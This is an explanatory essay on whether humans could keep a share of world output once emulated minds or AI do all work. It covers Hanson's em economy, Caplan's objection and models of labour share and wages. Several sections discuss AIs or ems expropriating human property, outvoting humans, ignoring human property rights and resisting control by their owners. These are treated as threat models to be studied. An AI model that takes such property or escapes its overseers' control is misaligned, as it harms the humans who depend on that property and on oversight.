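# Whether humans could keep a small share of output in an economy run by AI or emulated workers

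## The question, and the two tests a human share must pass

People today get their income mainly from work and from what they own, and governments redistribute part of it through taxes, pensions and benefits. Most households depend far more on work than on property. If machines or software copies of human brains did nearly all work, wages could shrink to almost nothing, and biological humans would have to live on what they own and what others give them. Economists and writers on the future have asked whether humans could live this way for long, and in particular whether they could keep even a small share of world output, such as 1%.

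An economy run by machines could be so much larger than today's that even 1% of it would keep everyone now alive in great comfort. Whether humans could keep that 1% is the harder question. Other owners might grow richer faster, until the human share had shrunk to a hundredth of a per cent, or they might take it.

### Emulations, full automation and rentiers

An emulation, or em, is a software copy of a particular human brain that can do that person's work. The economist Robin Hanson explained how someone might make one in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), where he called it an upload. Researchers would first learn how small units of the brain, such as synapses or single cells, respond to signals. They would then take a real brain apart, record the state of every unit and its connections to the others, and run a model of the whole brain on a computer. If the model of each unit is good enough,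 the computer should respond to any input much as the original brain would have. Researchers wouldn't need to know how the brain produces thought, just as a programmer can move software to a new kind of machine without knowing how the software works. Ems matter economically because they can be copied. In the scenario of Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, an employer can train one em for a job and then make a million copies of it.

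Machines might also replace human workers without copying anybody. Under full automation, machines can do every task that production and growth require, so human work is no longer necessary. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, sets two conditions for this. It must be technically feasible to automate every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and capital must be abundant. These conditions allow for people to keep working, possibly for high wages, and for buyers to always prefer some human performers, as long as buyers see a machine-made alternative as a fairly close substitute. Restrepo (2025), who expects the share of income earned by work to fall to zero, starts from a similar assumption, that computing power can do all economically valuable work.

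A rentier is someone who lives on income from property rather than work, such as a landlord or a retired teacher who lives on shares. Someone who lives on a state pension paid out of current taxes is not a rentier, because that money is a transfer from other people. In a comment on Hanson's book for Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan called the humans of the em economy "true rentiers", since they would own a great deal and contribute nothing.

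The question of the human share goes back at least to Hanson's 1994 essay, which discussed how uploads would affect wages and wealth and whether they might take over by force. In September 1998 he announced a first formal growth model, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, on a mailing list for futurists, and he later reworked it as *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. His 2016 book described a future in which humans must all retire but are collectively rich, as he summarized it in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016). Advances in AI then widened the debate. Restrepo wrote his forecast for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference volume in October 2025. Trammell and Patel's essay, from the same year, drew a reply from a reader who thought that AIs would end up owning the capital and humans roughly none of it. By September 2026 Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka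 had included AI-owned property in their equations, in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. Lawyers also joined the debate. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a form of company through which AI agents could hold assets, and addresses the objection that AIs might come to control a large part of the economy.

### Who receives the output

The output of an economy is the value of everything it produces in a given period. What buyers pay for it becomes someone's income, so statisticians can also measure output by adding up incomes. In the United States this sum, called gross domestic income, is about $33 trillion a year.

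The labour share is the fraction of output paid to people for work, including benefits. The latest official American figure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), is a preliminary 53.0% for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share peaked at 66.2% at the end of 1960, according to the chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. The series covers about 76% of the economy, leaving out farms, government, non-profit institutions and households. Across the whole economy, pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, down from a peak of about 58% in 1970, according to a Wall Street Journal article by Justin Lahart that also ran in the Hindustan Times as *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* (2026).

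The decline in these numbers began in the 1970s, so they don't measure how far AI has replaced workers. Lahart lists cheaper computing, globalization, very large and productive firms, weaker unions and lower taxes on capital among the causes. Official statistics also count the earnings of many law firm and hedge fund partners as profit, which explains part of the decline. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis told Lahart that AI could already be contributing, because it can do some of the tasks that highly paid people used to do.

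The capital share is the fraction of income that goes to owners of capital, which includes machines, buildings and software. According to Trammell and Patel, it has historically ranged from 20% to 40% in the developed world. Economists sometimes count land and other natural resources separately, but here all income that does not pay for human work counts as income from property.

The human share is the fraction of total output that goes to biological humans, from wages, property and transfers combined. It is still 100%. When the American labour share fell, the money went to shareholders, landlords and lenders, who are also humans or institutions that belong to humans. The labour share can therefore fall to any level without reducing the human share, which falls only when non-humans begin to receive income and keep it.

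A short formula shows where that could happen:

*h = w + (1 − w)(1 − z) + t*

Here *h* is the human share and *w* is the labour share. *z* is the fraction of all property income that goes to non-human owners, and *t* is net transfers from those owners to humans, as a fraction of output. An em that owns itself counts as a non-human owner, and its wage is included in *z*. In the United States today, *w* is roughly half and *z* and *t* are zero, so *h* is 1. If full automation drives *w* to zero, the formula becomes *h = (1 − z) + t*, and humans receive only the income from their own property and net transfers from non-human owners.

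Growiec and colleagues build a country's disposable income from much the same parts: wages, the return on capital, the return on AI services and a lump-sum transfer, after subtracting whatever belongs to outsiders. They point out that whether those outsiders are foreigners or autonomous AIs makes no difference to inequality among the country's people.

A transfer can raise *h* only if it comes from outside the human population. A basic income funded by taxing human shareholders moves money between humans without changing their total, though it may matter a great deal to the people who receive it. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to Trammell and Patel, and 42% held no stocks in 2022. Most humans could be destitute even if the human share were 100%, while a share of 1% might be enough to prevent this if it were spread evenly.

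### Share and level

Human income can rise even as the human share of output falls. Suppose world output grows a thousandfold while the human share drops from 100% to 1%. Human income is output times share, so it grows by a factor of 1,000 × 0.01, or ten. If the population has not changed, average income is also ten times higher. More generally, human income rises whenever output grows by a larger factor than the share shrinks by. If output doubled every year, the share could halve every year indefinitely without reducing human income. Trammell and Korinek point out that wages may likewise rise or fall under full automation, because they are the product of rapidly growing output and a rapidly shrinking labour share.

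Optimists rely on the level of human income. *Life after work*, published by Mechanize, a company that wants to automate jobs and so has an interest in the matter, argues that small holdings would buy a lot in a much richer world. It also calculates that if American output grew tenfold and tax revenue kept pace, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

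Some things, however, do not become more plentiful when output grows. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett expects land and energy to be the remaining constraints once machines can make more machines. Trammell and Patel estimate that all natural resources together earn around 5% of world income. They think this share could stay low for a long time before it rises, presumably to 100%, as the economy fills the planet with solar panels and robot factories.

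If natural resources receive 5% of world income, humans who receive 1% of output and own no land could rent at most a fifth of those resources, even if they spent their whole income on them. If their share fell to a thousandth of 1%, they could rent at most one part in five thousand, however many other goods they could afford. If resources came to take all of world income, a 1% share would rent at most 1% of them. So how many manufactured goods and how much software humans can buy depends on the level of their income, while how much living space and energy they can buy depends on their share of world income. Humans would be in a better position if they owned the land. If they kept all the world's natural resources and nothing else, their share would be 5%.

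### The economic test and the political test

To last, a human share of output must pass two tests. The economic test is that the share doesn't approach zero as the economy grows, assuming everyone's property is respected. The political test is that nobody takes the share away.

A group can fail the economic test even if nobody wrongs it. Human wages may vanish, and human wealth may then be diluted, meaning that it shrinks as a share of the total because other owners' wealth grows faster. Suppose humans and AIs each start with half of the world's capital, and human wealth grows at 5% a year while AI wealth grows at 10%. After a century, humans are about 130 times richer but own just under 1% of the total. High prices for land and energy can make this worse, because people whose rent and fuel bills grow faster than their income will eventually have to sell property to live, and they lose the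 future growth on whatever they sell.

Humans fail the political test if their property is expropriated, meaning taken without full compensation by force, by decree, or by a law or tax aimed at its owners. Soldiers can seize property in a day, or a legislature can take it over decades with a tax that falls only on the kind of property humans hold. An ordinary tax that every owner pays at the same rate does not count. Some legal changes are harder to classify, such as a statute allowing AIs to own land for the first time, which would take no one's property but would make dilution possible.

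Growiec and colleagues describe an economy that passes the political test but fails the economic one. AIs own capital in their own right and respect human property, and humans and AIs each accumulate capital. The human part of the economy nearly stagnates while the AI part booms, so the fraction of capital in human hands drifts towards zero. Growiec and colleagues sketch this outcome without deriving it from how much each side saves and earns, and it would be different if humans could invest their savings in the AI part.

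Caplan, by contrast, grants that humans in Hanson's em economy would hold most of the wealth. He objects that they would be vastly outnumbered and would contribute nothing, and he thinks that ems with human psychology would probably do terrible things to them. This is a guess about how ems would behave, but it shows why wealth alone is not enough to pass the political test. People can own a large fortune without being able to defend it, and a larger fortune gives others more reason to take it.

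The two dangers can also occur together, because the growth that dilutes the human share can give AIs a motive to seize what is left of it. In the last scenario that Growiec and colleagues consider, the human and AI economies compete for energy, land and minerals on one planet. AIs that are capable enough then stop respecting human property and set human incomes as they please, possibly at zero.

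Transfers depend on politics from the start, because they last only as long as somebody is willing to pay them or can be made to. Mechanize's $150,000 a year requires a state that keeps taxing the machine economy for people who no longer work in it. *How to Count AIs* also answers the worry about AI wealth with redistribution, and expects humans to keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. That may well be right, but this remedy for a human share that fails the economic test assumes that the share passes the political one. Growth models can't support that assumption, since they usually take property rights as given. The nearest thing to evidence on whether owners without power keep their property is the record of groups that were once in that position.

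## Hanson's emulation economy, with humans as retirees

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that ems arrive before any other kind of cheap human-level AI, and uses standard results from economics, physics and other fields to work out what would follow. He doesn't recommend the resulting future, in which humans are rich and retired. Progress in AI since 2016 has made it look unlikely that ems will come first. Much of what he wrote about human property would still apply in an economy with any workers who are fast, cheap to copy and far more numerous than people, though some of it depends on ems having human minds.

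### Copying, wages and growth

The rest of the scenario follows from cheap copying. Hanson's 1994 essay illustrates the effect on wages with a contract lawyer who is an upload. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy can even borrow the price of its own computer and repay the loan from its earnings. Copying continues until the wage falls to the lowest level that any capable upload lawyer will accept, and by then a large fraction of contract lawyers are copies of one person. Only a few uploads need to reason this way, because everyone else in the trade then has to match their price or leave.

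In the book, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities once about a thousand humans have become ems and engineers have found about a thousand useful tweaks to em minds. A biological human, who needs food and a house, can't compete at that price.

Hanson told MIT IDE that ems would typically run at 1,000 times human speed and have a useful career of perhaps a century as they experience it. That is about five weeks on a human calendar.

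Hanson assumes that the em economy doubles every month. Caplan's review of the book for Econlib includes Hanson's two arguments for this. The first is that some 3D printers can make about half of their own parts in three days. If they could make the other half just as quickly, a printer could copy itself in a week, and if the other half took ten times as long, it would need about five weeks. The second is that farming economies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies much faster than farming ones, so another jump of similar size would give a doubling time between a week and a month. At one doubling a month, output grows about 4,000-fold in a year and 17 million-fold in two. Hanson expects the era to last only a year or two.

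Caplan thinks Hanson's growth forecast is absurd. He expects zoning, regulation and scarce resources to slow everything down, and says he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. In *Caplan on Age of Em* (2016), Hanson answered that the same reasoning would have ruled out the earlier jumps to farming and industry. Even if Hanson's forecast is far too high, human property is no safer, because the danger Caplan raises depends on how fast ems think, not on how fast the economy grows.

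Humans earn no wages in this world, but at the start they own everything it grows from, including land, shares, bonds and patents. Caplan had earlier summarized the result in *What the Future Holds* as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". The economist Julian Simon thought population growth makes the world richer, while Thomas Malthus expected it to keep most people at subsistence.

Hanson expects wages to make up a larger fraction of world income, with ems earning them. But ems would spend most of this income on what they need to exist, such as computers, energy, cooling and space, and the money would go to whoever owns those things. Human retirees would live on the rent, interest and profits of an economy that mostly maintains its workers and makes more of them.

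### What happens to human wealth

In his 1994 essay, Hanson wrote that a person who was not an upload could stop working and "yet get richer and richer". For this to be true of most people, they would need to hold a mix of all kinds of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to uploads. The law would have to allow such lending, and a large part of upload wages would have to go to repaying the loans. People whose main asset is their own ability to work would lose out, so he suggested ways for them to trade part of their future wages for shares.

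If voters demanded help for the losers, Hanson preferred taxing uploads to banning them. He noted that, if each copy counts as a person, the tax would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich.

Hanson's growth model shows how fast wages would fall. Output depends on labour, computers, other capital and the general level of technology, and labour is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. While such machines are too expensive, nobody buys them, and human wages rise in step with output per person. Once they are worth buying, investors keep adding them until one more intelligent machine earns no more than one more ordinary computer. A human doing the same work can't earn more than the machine. If the interest rate is constant, wages therefore fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years if computer prices do.

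The growth rate of output in the model is

*g = (a + αn + γp) / (1 − β − γ)*

where *a* is the growth of general technology, *n* the growth of the human population and *p* the rate at which computer prices fall. The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* measure how strongly output responds to labour, other capital and computers. Hanson chose cautious values: 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02 for the weights, 1% for technology, 1.5% for population, and computer prices that halve every two years. This gives growth of 4.3% a year. When machines can do human work, the population term drops out and computers take over the weight of labour, so *γ* jumps from 0.02 to 0.27. Growth rises to 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months.

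Hanson's model assumes, rather than shows, that humans keep a share of capital. He says that human consumption could rise rapidly if humans keep a fixed fraction of capital, perhaps including a claim on machine wages through ownership or debt. In one variant, buyers insist on human workers for certain services. If these jobs keep a weight of 0.05 in production, output takes 27 months to double instead of 18, and human wages grow along with world output. Human workers would then receive about 5% of output even if they owned nothing.

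Elsewhere Hanson expected the fraction to decline. In the 1994 essay, he advised readers who would not want to be copied in large numbers to get used to their descendants being "a rich but marginalized lineage" with a declining fraction of total wealth. He reasoned that, through a kind of natural selection, uploads would come to dominate if they invested their income wherever it earned their line of copies the highest long-term return and gave up every comfort that didn't pay for itself. Human owners who spent some of their income on enjoying life would fall behind. If the economy doubled every month while human wealth doubled eleven times a year, humans would lose half their share every year. In his reply to Caplan, Hanson wrote only that humans could own most of the em world "for a while".

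The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the same kind of economy in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter on futures where no single AI takes over. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, he assumes that cheap substitutes for human workers are introduced quickly, with little regulation and strong protection of property. Bostrom compares humans with horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s, after tractors and cars replaced them. Unlike horses, humans own capital. If AI counts as capital, the owners of capital, who received about 30% of world income when he wrote, would receive nearly all of it. Even a small holding from before the transition could grow into a fortune. People with no wealth would depend on pensions, charity or the state, and if the human population kept growing, income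 per person could still fall back to subsistence.

Bostrom also doubts that humans could earn as much on their wealth as machines earn on theirs, because an owner who is both rich and highly skilled can find better investments than one who is merely rich. He concludes that the machines' share of the economy would approach 100%, unless humans had completely solved the problem of getting machines to do what their owners want. If they had, a human could have a machine manage her savings at no cost and earn the same return as any machine. Human wealth might grow in absolute terms either way. All this assumes that the law protects property. Bostrom adds that if it doesn't, humans could lose everything before they had time to react.

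### Why ems might leave human property alone

The humans in this scenario are rich, idle and vastly outnumbered, so Hanson has to explain why the ems would keep paying them. He compares these humans to today's retirees. He says workers don't kill retirees and take their savings partly because doing so would endanger the legal, financial and political system that the workers themselves rely on, and partly because many workers have retired relatives and friends. Ems might hold back for the same reasons, but only if they used the same legal, financial and political systems as humans, or closely connected ones, and kept many direct social ties with humans.

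Hanson himself points out a weakness in the comparison, which is that workers respect pensions partly because they expect to draw one, and no em expects to become a human. His answer is that ems retire too. After their subjective century, their minds are too inflexible to compete with younger ems, and they move to slower hardware that is cheap to run. Like humans, retired ems are slow and unproductive and depend on property in a world run by fast workers. If working ems made it normal to rob slow and idle owners, they would put their own old age at risk.

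Hanson had used a similar argument in 1994, when he asked why short people don't revolt one night and kill all the tall people. One reason is that they know blond people might be next, and nobody could say where it would end. This fear deters attackers only if they can't draw a line that leaves them safe. In *Retiring Humans*, Hanson described a talk he gave to about 70 retired people, many of whom still thought that only empathy protects them, and complained that many people find the economic reasons hard to appreciate. A reader replied that robots would have a very clear characteristic to coordinate around. Ems could expropriate biological humans under a rule that spared all retired ems. The weakest point in the retiree argument is its assumption that ems wouldn't trust such a rule to stay narrow.

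The condition about social ties also looks hard to meet. In 1994 Hanson observed that violence is more common between groups that live apart, and he warned against banishing uploads to space, the seas or the attic. Yet in *The Age of Em* the ems live in a few dense cities, far from the humans. For an em at the typical speed, one minute of human conversation lasts about 17 hours. It isn't clear how many friendships would survive that, although retired ems, who run more slowly, could maintain some.

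Humans would therefore have to rely mostly on shared law, the focus of Hanson's 2009 blog post "Prefer Law to Values". He asked readers to imagine that they had to leave their country and choose another one. Most would look for people they liked, cheap goods and safety from theft. Few would choose a country because its people were weak and stupid, or because they gave the right answers in a survey of values. Once robots are vastly more capable than humans, he suggested, the choice is like picking a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell and mostly needs the locals to respect her property. He thought that if the robots keep the peace with humans by the same law they use among themselves, humans could have a long and prosperous future in whatever strange world the robots make.

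This gives the robots a reason of their own to preserve the law, and later proposals to give AIs property rights develop the idea much further. But humans, like retirees who move abroad, would not write that law. In the same post Hanson conceded that citizens of a democracy might worry about large numbers of immigrants voting to overturn the law that lets the citizens prosper. Ems could do this within days. Hanson thinks that one vote per em would work badly and that votes weighted by speed are feasible. With speed weighting, a typical em's vote would count a thousand times as much as a human's. Ems could then tax land or shares held by biological humans by majority vote, without a revolt.

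### Caplan's objection

Caplan disputed the retiree argument because ems live through millennia in one human year. Even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, he wrote, the chance per human year would be around 40%.

If humans have a chance *r* of losing everything in each generation, the chance that they lose it within *n* generations is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. With *r* at 0.5%, Caplan's figure requires about 100 generations a year, since 1 − 0.995^100 is 39%. Ems at Hanson's typical speed experience 1,000 years in one human year, so each generation would last only ten subjective years. Generations of 25 years, as for humans, would give 40 a year, and generations as long as an em's full career would give ten.

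| Length of an em generation, in subjective years | Generations per human year | Chance of expropriation within one year | Within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 25 | 40 | 18% | 33% |
| 100 | 10 | 5% | 10% |

Caplan could also reach 100 generations by supposing that ems run two and a half times faster than Hanson says, with generations of ordinary length. His 0.5% is an illustration, and he doesn't derive it from anything. Working backwards may be more useful. For humans to have a 90% chance of keeping their property through a two-year em era, with 40 generations a year, the risk per generation would have to be about one in 760. Property rights would have to fail, on average, only once in 19,000 years of em experience, far longer than any human state has lasted. So the objection is strong even if one halves Caplan's numbers.

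The formula also assumes that the risk is the same in every generation and that one generation's restraint is no evidence about the next's. Caplan thought the risk would rise. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he predicted that ems would develop a separate identity and social network within a few of their own generations, which would make violent conflict between the groups more likely. If the risk climbed steadily from 0.5% to 2.5% over 100 generations, the cumulative risk would be 78% instead of 39%.

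Independence between generations is also doubtful, but it biases the estimate in the other direction. Most of Hanson's ems are copies of the best few hundred humans, so successive generations would be much more alike than human generations are. Suppose there is a 90% chance that these people would never turn on humans, and a 10% chance that each generation of them would have a 5% risk of doing so. The risk in the first generation is again 0.5%. Over 100 generations, however, the total risk is only about 10%, and it hardly grows after that, because dangerous ems would almost certainly have acted by then. Each peaceful generation would be evidence that the ems are safe. Caplan's 39% is therefore correct for someone who is sure that the risk is 0.5% every time, but too high for someone who chose 0.5% because they don't know what ems would be like.

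How fast ems could take human property depends on the kind of property. They could alter a share register or pass a law at their own speed, but to seize a distant farm they would have to move physical things, and an hour's drive lasts about six weeks for a typical em. Human land may therefore be safer than human shares, at least as long as the ems leave the countryside alone.

Hanson replied, without disputing the arithmetic, that Caplan had read more reassurance into the passage than he intended, since "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry". He added that even if humans survived the em era, he could say little about what came afterwards. He also wrote that he took Caplan's objections about em growth and em working conditions most seriously. In *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, Caplan told him to forget about guarantees. He wrote that the argument implied humans would probably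 be wiped out one year into the em era, and that Hanson should explain why if it was wrong.

Caplan overstates his result here. A 39% chance is less than even, and at 100 generations a year the cumulative risk doesn't pass 50% until about 17 months. He also switches from the risk that people's property is taken to the risk that they are killed. On his numbers, humans would still have a 37% chance of keeping everything for two years, which is arguably compatible with a reasonable hope. But Hanson's reply doesn't settle the question, because he explains why the risk in any one generation might be low without showing that it would be low enough to keep the cumulative risk low over so many generations.

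Caplan didn't believe that ems would rob anyone. Employers can choose whom to copy, and he expected them to choose humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. He thought such docile ems would pose no serious threat to humanity, even in the long run. His calculation was meant to show what follows if ems are as human as Hanson says.

Hanson had come close to this view in 1994, when he wrote that investors would look for capable people with the most extreme and pliable values. By 2016 he resisted it. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a reply to another reviewer, he argued that workers who take breaks are more productive, and that people who focus only on their tasks often lose out to those who build relationships and manage office politics. He may be right, but an em who is good at office politics would presumably also be good at organizing a majority against the humans.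 When a reader of Caplan's review suggested that humans would control the ems from the beginning, Hanson answered that control isn't always easy, and told the reader to consider how much control stockholders have over public firms.

The retiree argument works best for the ems who are most dangerous. Only ems with human minds would worry about their old age or feel loyal to human friends, but they might also come to resent supporting a small class of idle owners. Docile ems would not need these reasons, since they would obey whoever owned them. But a few humans with a large and obedient workforce could then dispossess all the others, leaving most humans with no share of output even if the total human share stayed the same.

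## Full automation and the share earned by work

In Hanson's scenario, humans live off their property because ems undercut their wages. Other economists have asked whether people might still earn something from work after machines can do all of it. If wages fell to a fiftieth of the share of output that American workers receive today, they would still make up about 1% of output.

### Wages set by the price of computing power

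Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens to wages when computers can do every kind of work and the supply of computing power keeps growing. He counts the energy needed for physical tasks as part of computing power. Each task has its own exchange rate, the amount of computing power a machine needs to match one worker. Restrepo assumes that enough computing power can always match a worker, though the amount can be very large. Making up for a therapist's human touch, for example, might be too expensive to be practical.

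He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work the economy needs more of to keep growing, such as energy, food, logistics, science and defence. If its supply stayed fixed while everything else grew, its price would rise without limit. The supply of supplementary work can stay fixed without limiting growth elsewhere or making that work extremely expensive. He suggests this kind may include hospitality, crafts, literature, the work of judges and academic economics.

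Machines eventually do at least part of the work in every bottleneck task. If they did half of these tasks and humans did the other half, output from the machines' half would grow every year while output from the humans' half stayed the same. Before long, an extra computer would add more to total output in the humans' tasks than in the machines'. People can keep working in bottleneck tasks, but their labor no longer limits growth. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because computers are more valuable elsewhere.

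From then on, output is

*Y = A(Q + H) + N*

Here *Q* is the economy's computing power, and *H* is the computing power it would take to replace the people who work alongside machines. *A* is what one unit of computing power produces, and *N* is the output of people whose work is not automated. Workers and computers could make each other more productive before automation, but after it their contributions only add up. A worker therefore adds the same amount to output however much computing power the economy has.

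Suppose a unit of computing power rents for $2 an hour, and a machine needs 15 units to do an accountant's job. The accountant then earns $30 an hour. Employers won't pay her more, because a machine would do the job for $30. If she earned less, employers would compete to hire her, because she frees $30 worth of computing power for other uses. People in supplementary jobs earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise employers would automate those jobs too. If the number of computers doubles, output roughly doubles but these wages stay the same, so the labour share approaches zero as computing power grows.

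Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, and that all the world's computers could perform about 10^21 in 2023. If replacing a worker takes as much computation as a brain performs, those computers could do the work of between 1,000 and 100,000 people. For 4 billion human workers to make up only 1% of the total, computing power would have to grow by a factor of between 4 million and 400 million, which is 22 to 29 doublings. Better software would reduce the growth needed. If programmers halved the computation needed for every task, wages in Restrepo's model would not change, because each unit of computing power would produce twice as much, but the labour share would fall by nearly half.

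He also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before. If a small group of them moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, each would produce output worth the old average wage. In a competitive economy, moving them can't raise total output, so they must already produce at least that much outside the zone, where their wages match what they produce. Individual workers can still lose, because a rare skill stops earning a premium once a machine has it. The proof also assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs.

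### When more AI lowers the labour share

Restrepo's equation describes the end of the process. Until then, the effect of more AI on the labour share depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another. If the elasticity between labour and AI is 2, a 10% rise in wages relative to the cost of AI leads firms to use about 20% more AI per worker.

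Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, studies an economy that uses labour, AI and ordinary physical capital. He shows that more AI lowers the labour share if and only if labour and AI are gross substitutes, meaning that their elasticity of substitution is above 1. Below 1, they are gross complements. AI is then of little use without people to work with it, so adding more raises the labour share. With other capital fixed, more AI lowers wages only if the elasticity is above about 3. Between 1 and about 3, wages rise but the labour share falls, because output grows faster than wages. At Yango's preferred value of 2, adding 10% more AI raises output by 1.4% and wages by 0.35%, and the labour share falls by about 1% of its previous level.

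The table applies his equations to much larger increases. At the start, labour receives 53% of income, AI 14% and other capital 33%. The number of workers and the amount of other capital stay fixed.

| Elasticity between labour and AI | Labour share after a thousandfold increase in AI | Wages after that increase, compared with the start | Labour share after a millionfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
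| 0.5 | 67% | 1.5 times | 67% |
| 1 | 53% | 2.6 times | 53% |
| 2 | 7% | 2.0 times | 0.26% |
| 3 | 2.5% | unchanged | 0.03% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 0.26% | 0.17 times | 0.0003% |

At an elasticity of 2, the labour share falls to 1% once the amount of AI has grown about 65,000-fold, and by then wages have nearly quadrupled. The same effect may already be possible on a smaller scale in the United States, where *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would raise average wages while lowering the labour share.

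The economist Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argues that AI will never be a perfect substitute for people. To be one, an AI that replaces ten programmers would also have to replace exactly ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. Even between highly skilled and less skilled humans, the elasticity of substitution is just under 2. He is probably right about AI today, but this wouldn't protect the labour share under full automation, because the elasticity between people and AI could be 2 now and become infinite later. Restrepo also lets the exchange rate between labour and computing power differ from task to task, and still finds that the two end up simply adding together. Once machines do some of every essential task, hiring one more person saves a fixed amount of computing power in the task where machines are least efficient.

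Suppose machines are perfect substitutes for human workers, and 4 billion people work alongside machines that do the work of 4 trillion people. If two thirds of all income pays for human and machine work, humans do 1/1,001 of the work and earn two thirds of that fraction of output, or about 0.07%. They would earn at least 1% only if there were no more than about 66 machine workers per human worker. If the machine workforce started out the same size as the human workforce and doubled every year, the human labour share would fall below 1% in the seventh year.

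Some economists expect the fall to stop much earlier. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the labour share settles at about 40% if no new human tasks appear, and at about 60% if new tasks fully offset automation. New tasks have helped workers in the past, but under full automation machines could do the new tasks too.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Brian Albrecht (2026) argues that the labour share would fall to zero only under very specific conditions. Unless machines are perfect substitutes for workers, he argues, capital would have to grow without limit, and investors would keep adding machines only while each new one earned enough to cover its depreciation and the return savers require. AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year, mainly because better hardware replaces it. If savers also want a 3% return, each additional machine must yield 33% a year, however many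 already exist. Once yields on additional machines fell below that, investment would only replace old ones, and the capital share might settle at 70% or 80%.

That would leave workers with far more than 1%. But Albrecht's argument concerns a share of exactly zero, and the labour share can fall below 1% without infinite capital. In the example above, sixty-six machine workers per person are enough. Obsolescence may also slow the growth of capital less than he expects. A machine loses value because next year's model does more work for the same money, so the progress that raises the required yield also lets each dollar buy more machine workers.

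### When wages fall below subsistence

Barnett's essay for Epoch AI uses a standard production function to find out when wages fall in absolute terms:

*Y = A L^a K^b*

*L* is now all labour, human and AI together, *K* is other capital such as factories and railways, and *A* is the level of technology. The wage is what one more worker adds to output, *a A L^(a−1) K^b*. Because *a* is less than 1, each additional worker lowers the wage unless capital or technology grows too.

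In the example of 4 billion people and 4 trillion machine workers, *a* is two thirds and *b* is one third. If the machine workers arrive while other capital stays the same, wages fall by 90%. Wages return to their old level if other capital also grows 1,001-fold, or if technology improves tenfold without that growth in capital. Humans earn 0.07% of output in all three cases.

Barnett thinks AIs could multiply faster than the ordinary capital they work with. The world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would require lengthy planning and permitting. A sudden shortage of ordinary capital could therefore push wages down sharply. But AIs could also help build factories and invent better technology, and he thinks it plausible that wages would hold up or rise for many years.

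He is more pessimistic about the long run, because nobody can manufacture land. If land and other natural resources receive 5% of income, and labour and capital both grow a thousandfold on the same planet, wages fall by 29% unless technology makes up the difference. The improvement needed is small, but every further thousandfold expansion requires another one, and technology can't improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

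In the past, starvation put a floor under wages. When wages fell too low, people died, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. If AIs can do the same work, the floor becomes the cost of running an AI, as with Hanson's ems, and that may be less than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett guesses there is a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below human subsistence by 2045, and a two-in-three chance by 2125.

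Restrepo reaches a more optimistic result because he leaves land out. He acknowledges that workers in a zone without AI would have to compete with the rest of the economy for land and energy, and that his proof fails when they do. He argues, however, that AI would also help expand the supply of both, and that wages and land rents combined would still rise. That might help workers who own land, but tenants' wages could fall while their rent rose.

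### Comparative advantage and the case of horses

Economists often answer such forecasts with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo illustrated with trade in cloth and wine between England and Portugal. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI can write 1,000 reports or cook 100 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. The AI gives up ten reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only one. The person should cook, and the AI should be willing to trade up to ten reports for a meal.

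The principle therefore implies that the person will have a job, but also that she will earn at most ten reports an hour, since above that price the AI would do its own cooking. If land is so expensive that a day's food costs 200 reports, she can't feed herself by working ten hours a day, because she would earn at most 100. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the same distinction between knowing who should do which task and knowing that the market wage is enough to live on.

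Ricardo's example also leaves out the difficulty of working together. In a June 2026 podcast with Patel, Trammell agreed that it could be hard to fit people into production built for AIs that think thousands of times faster. One slow or unreliable human step could lower the quality of everything that follows. A reader of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* compared this to a toddler who offers to make dinner out of $77 worth of ingredients. Such a helper does more harm than good, so hiring them would not make sense even at a wage of zero.

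Comparative advantage didn't keep the horses in Bostrom's comparison employed. The economic historian Gregory Clark, in a passage reprinted with The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, writes that there was always a wage at which every working horse in England could have kept its job, but it was too low to pay for the horse's feed. Engines took a long time to take over every task. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, most American farms in 1940 still had horses or mules and no tractor, and only 5% had a tractor and no draft animals.

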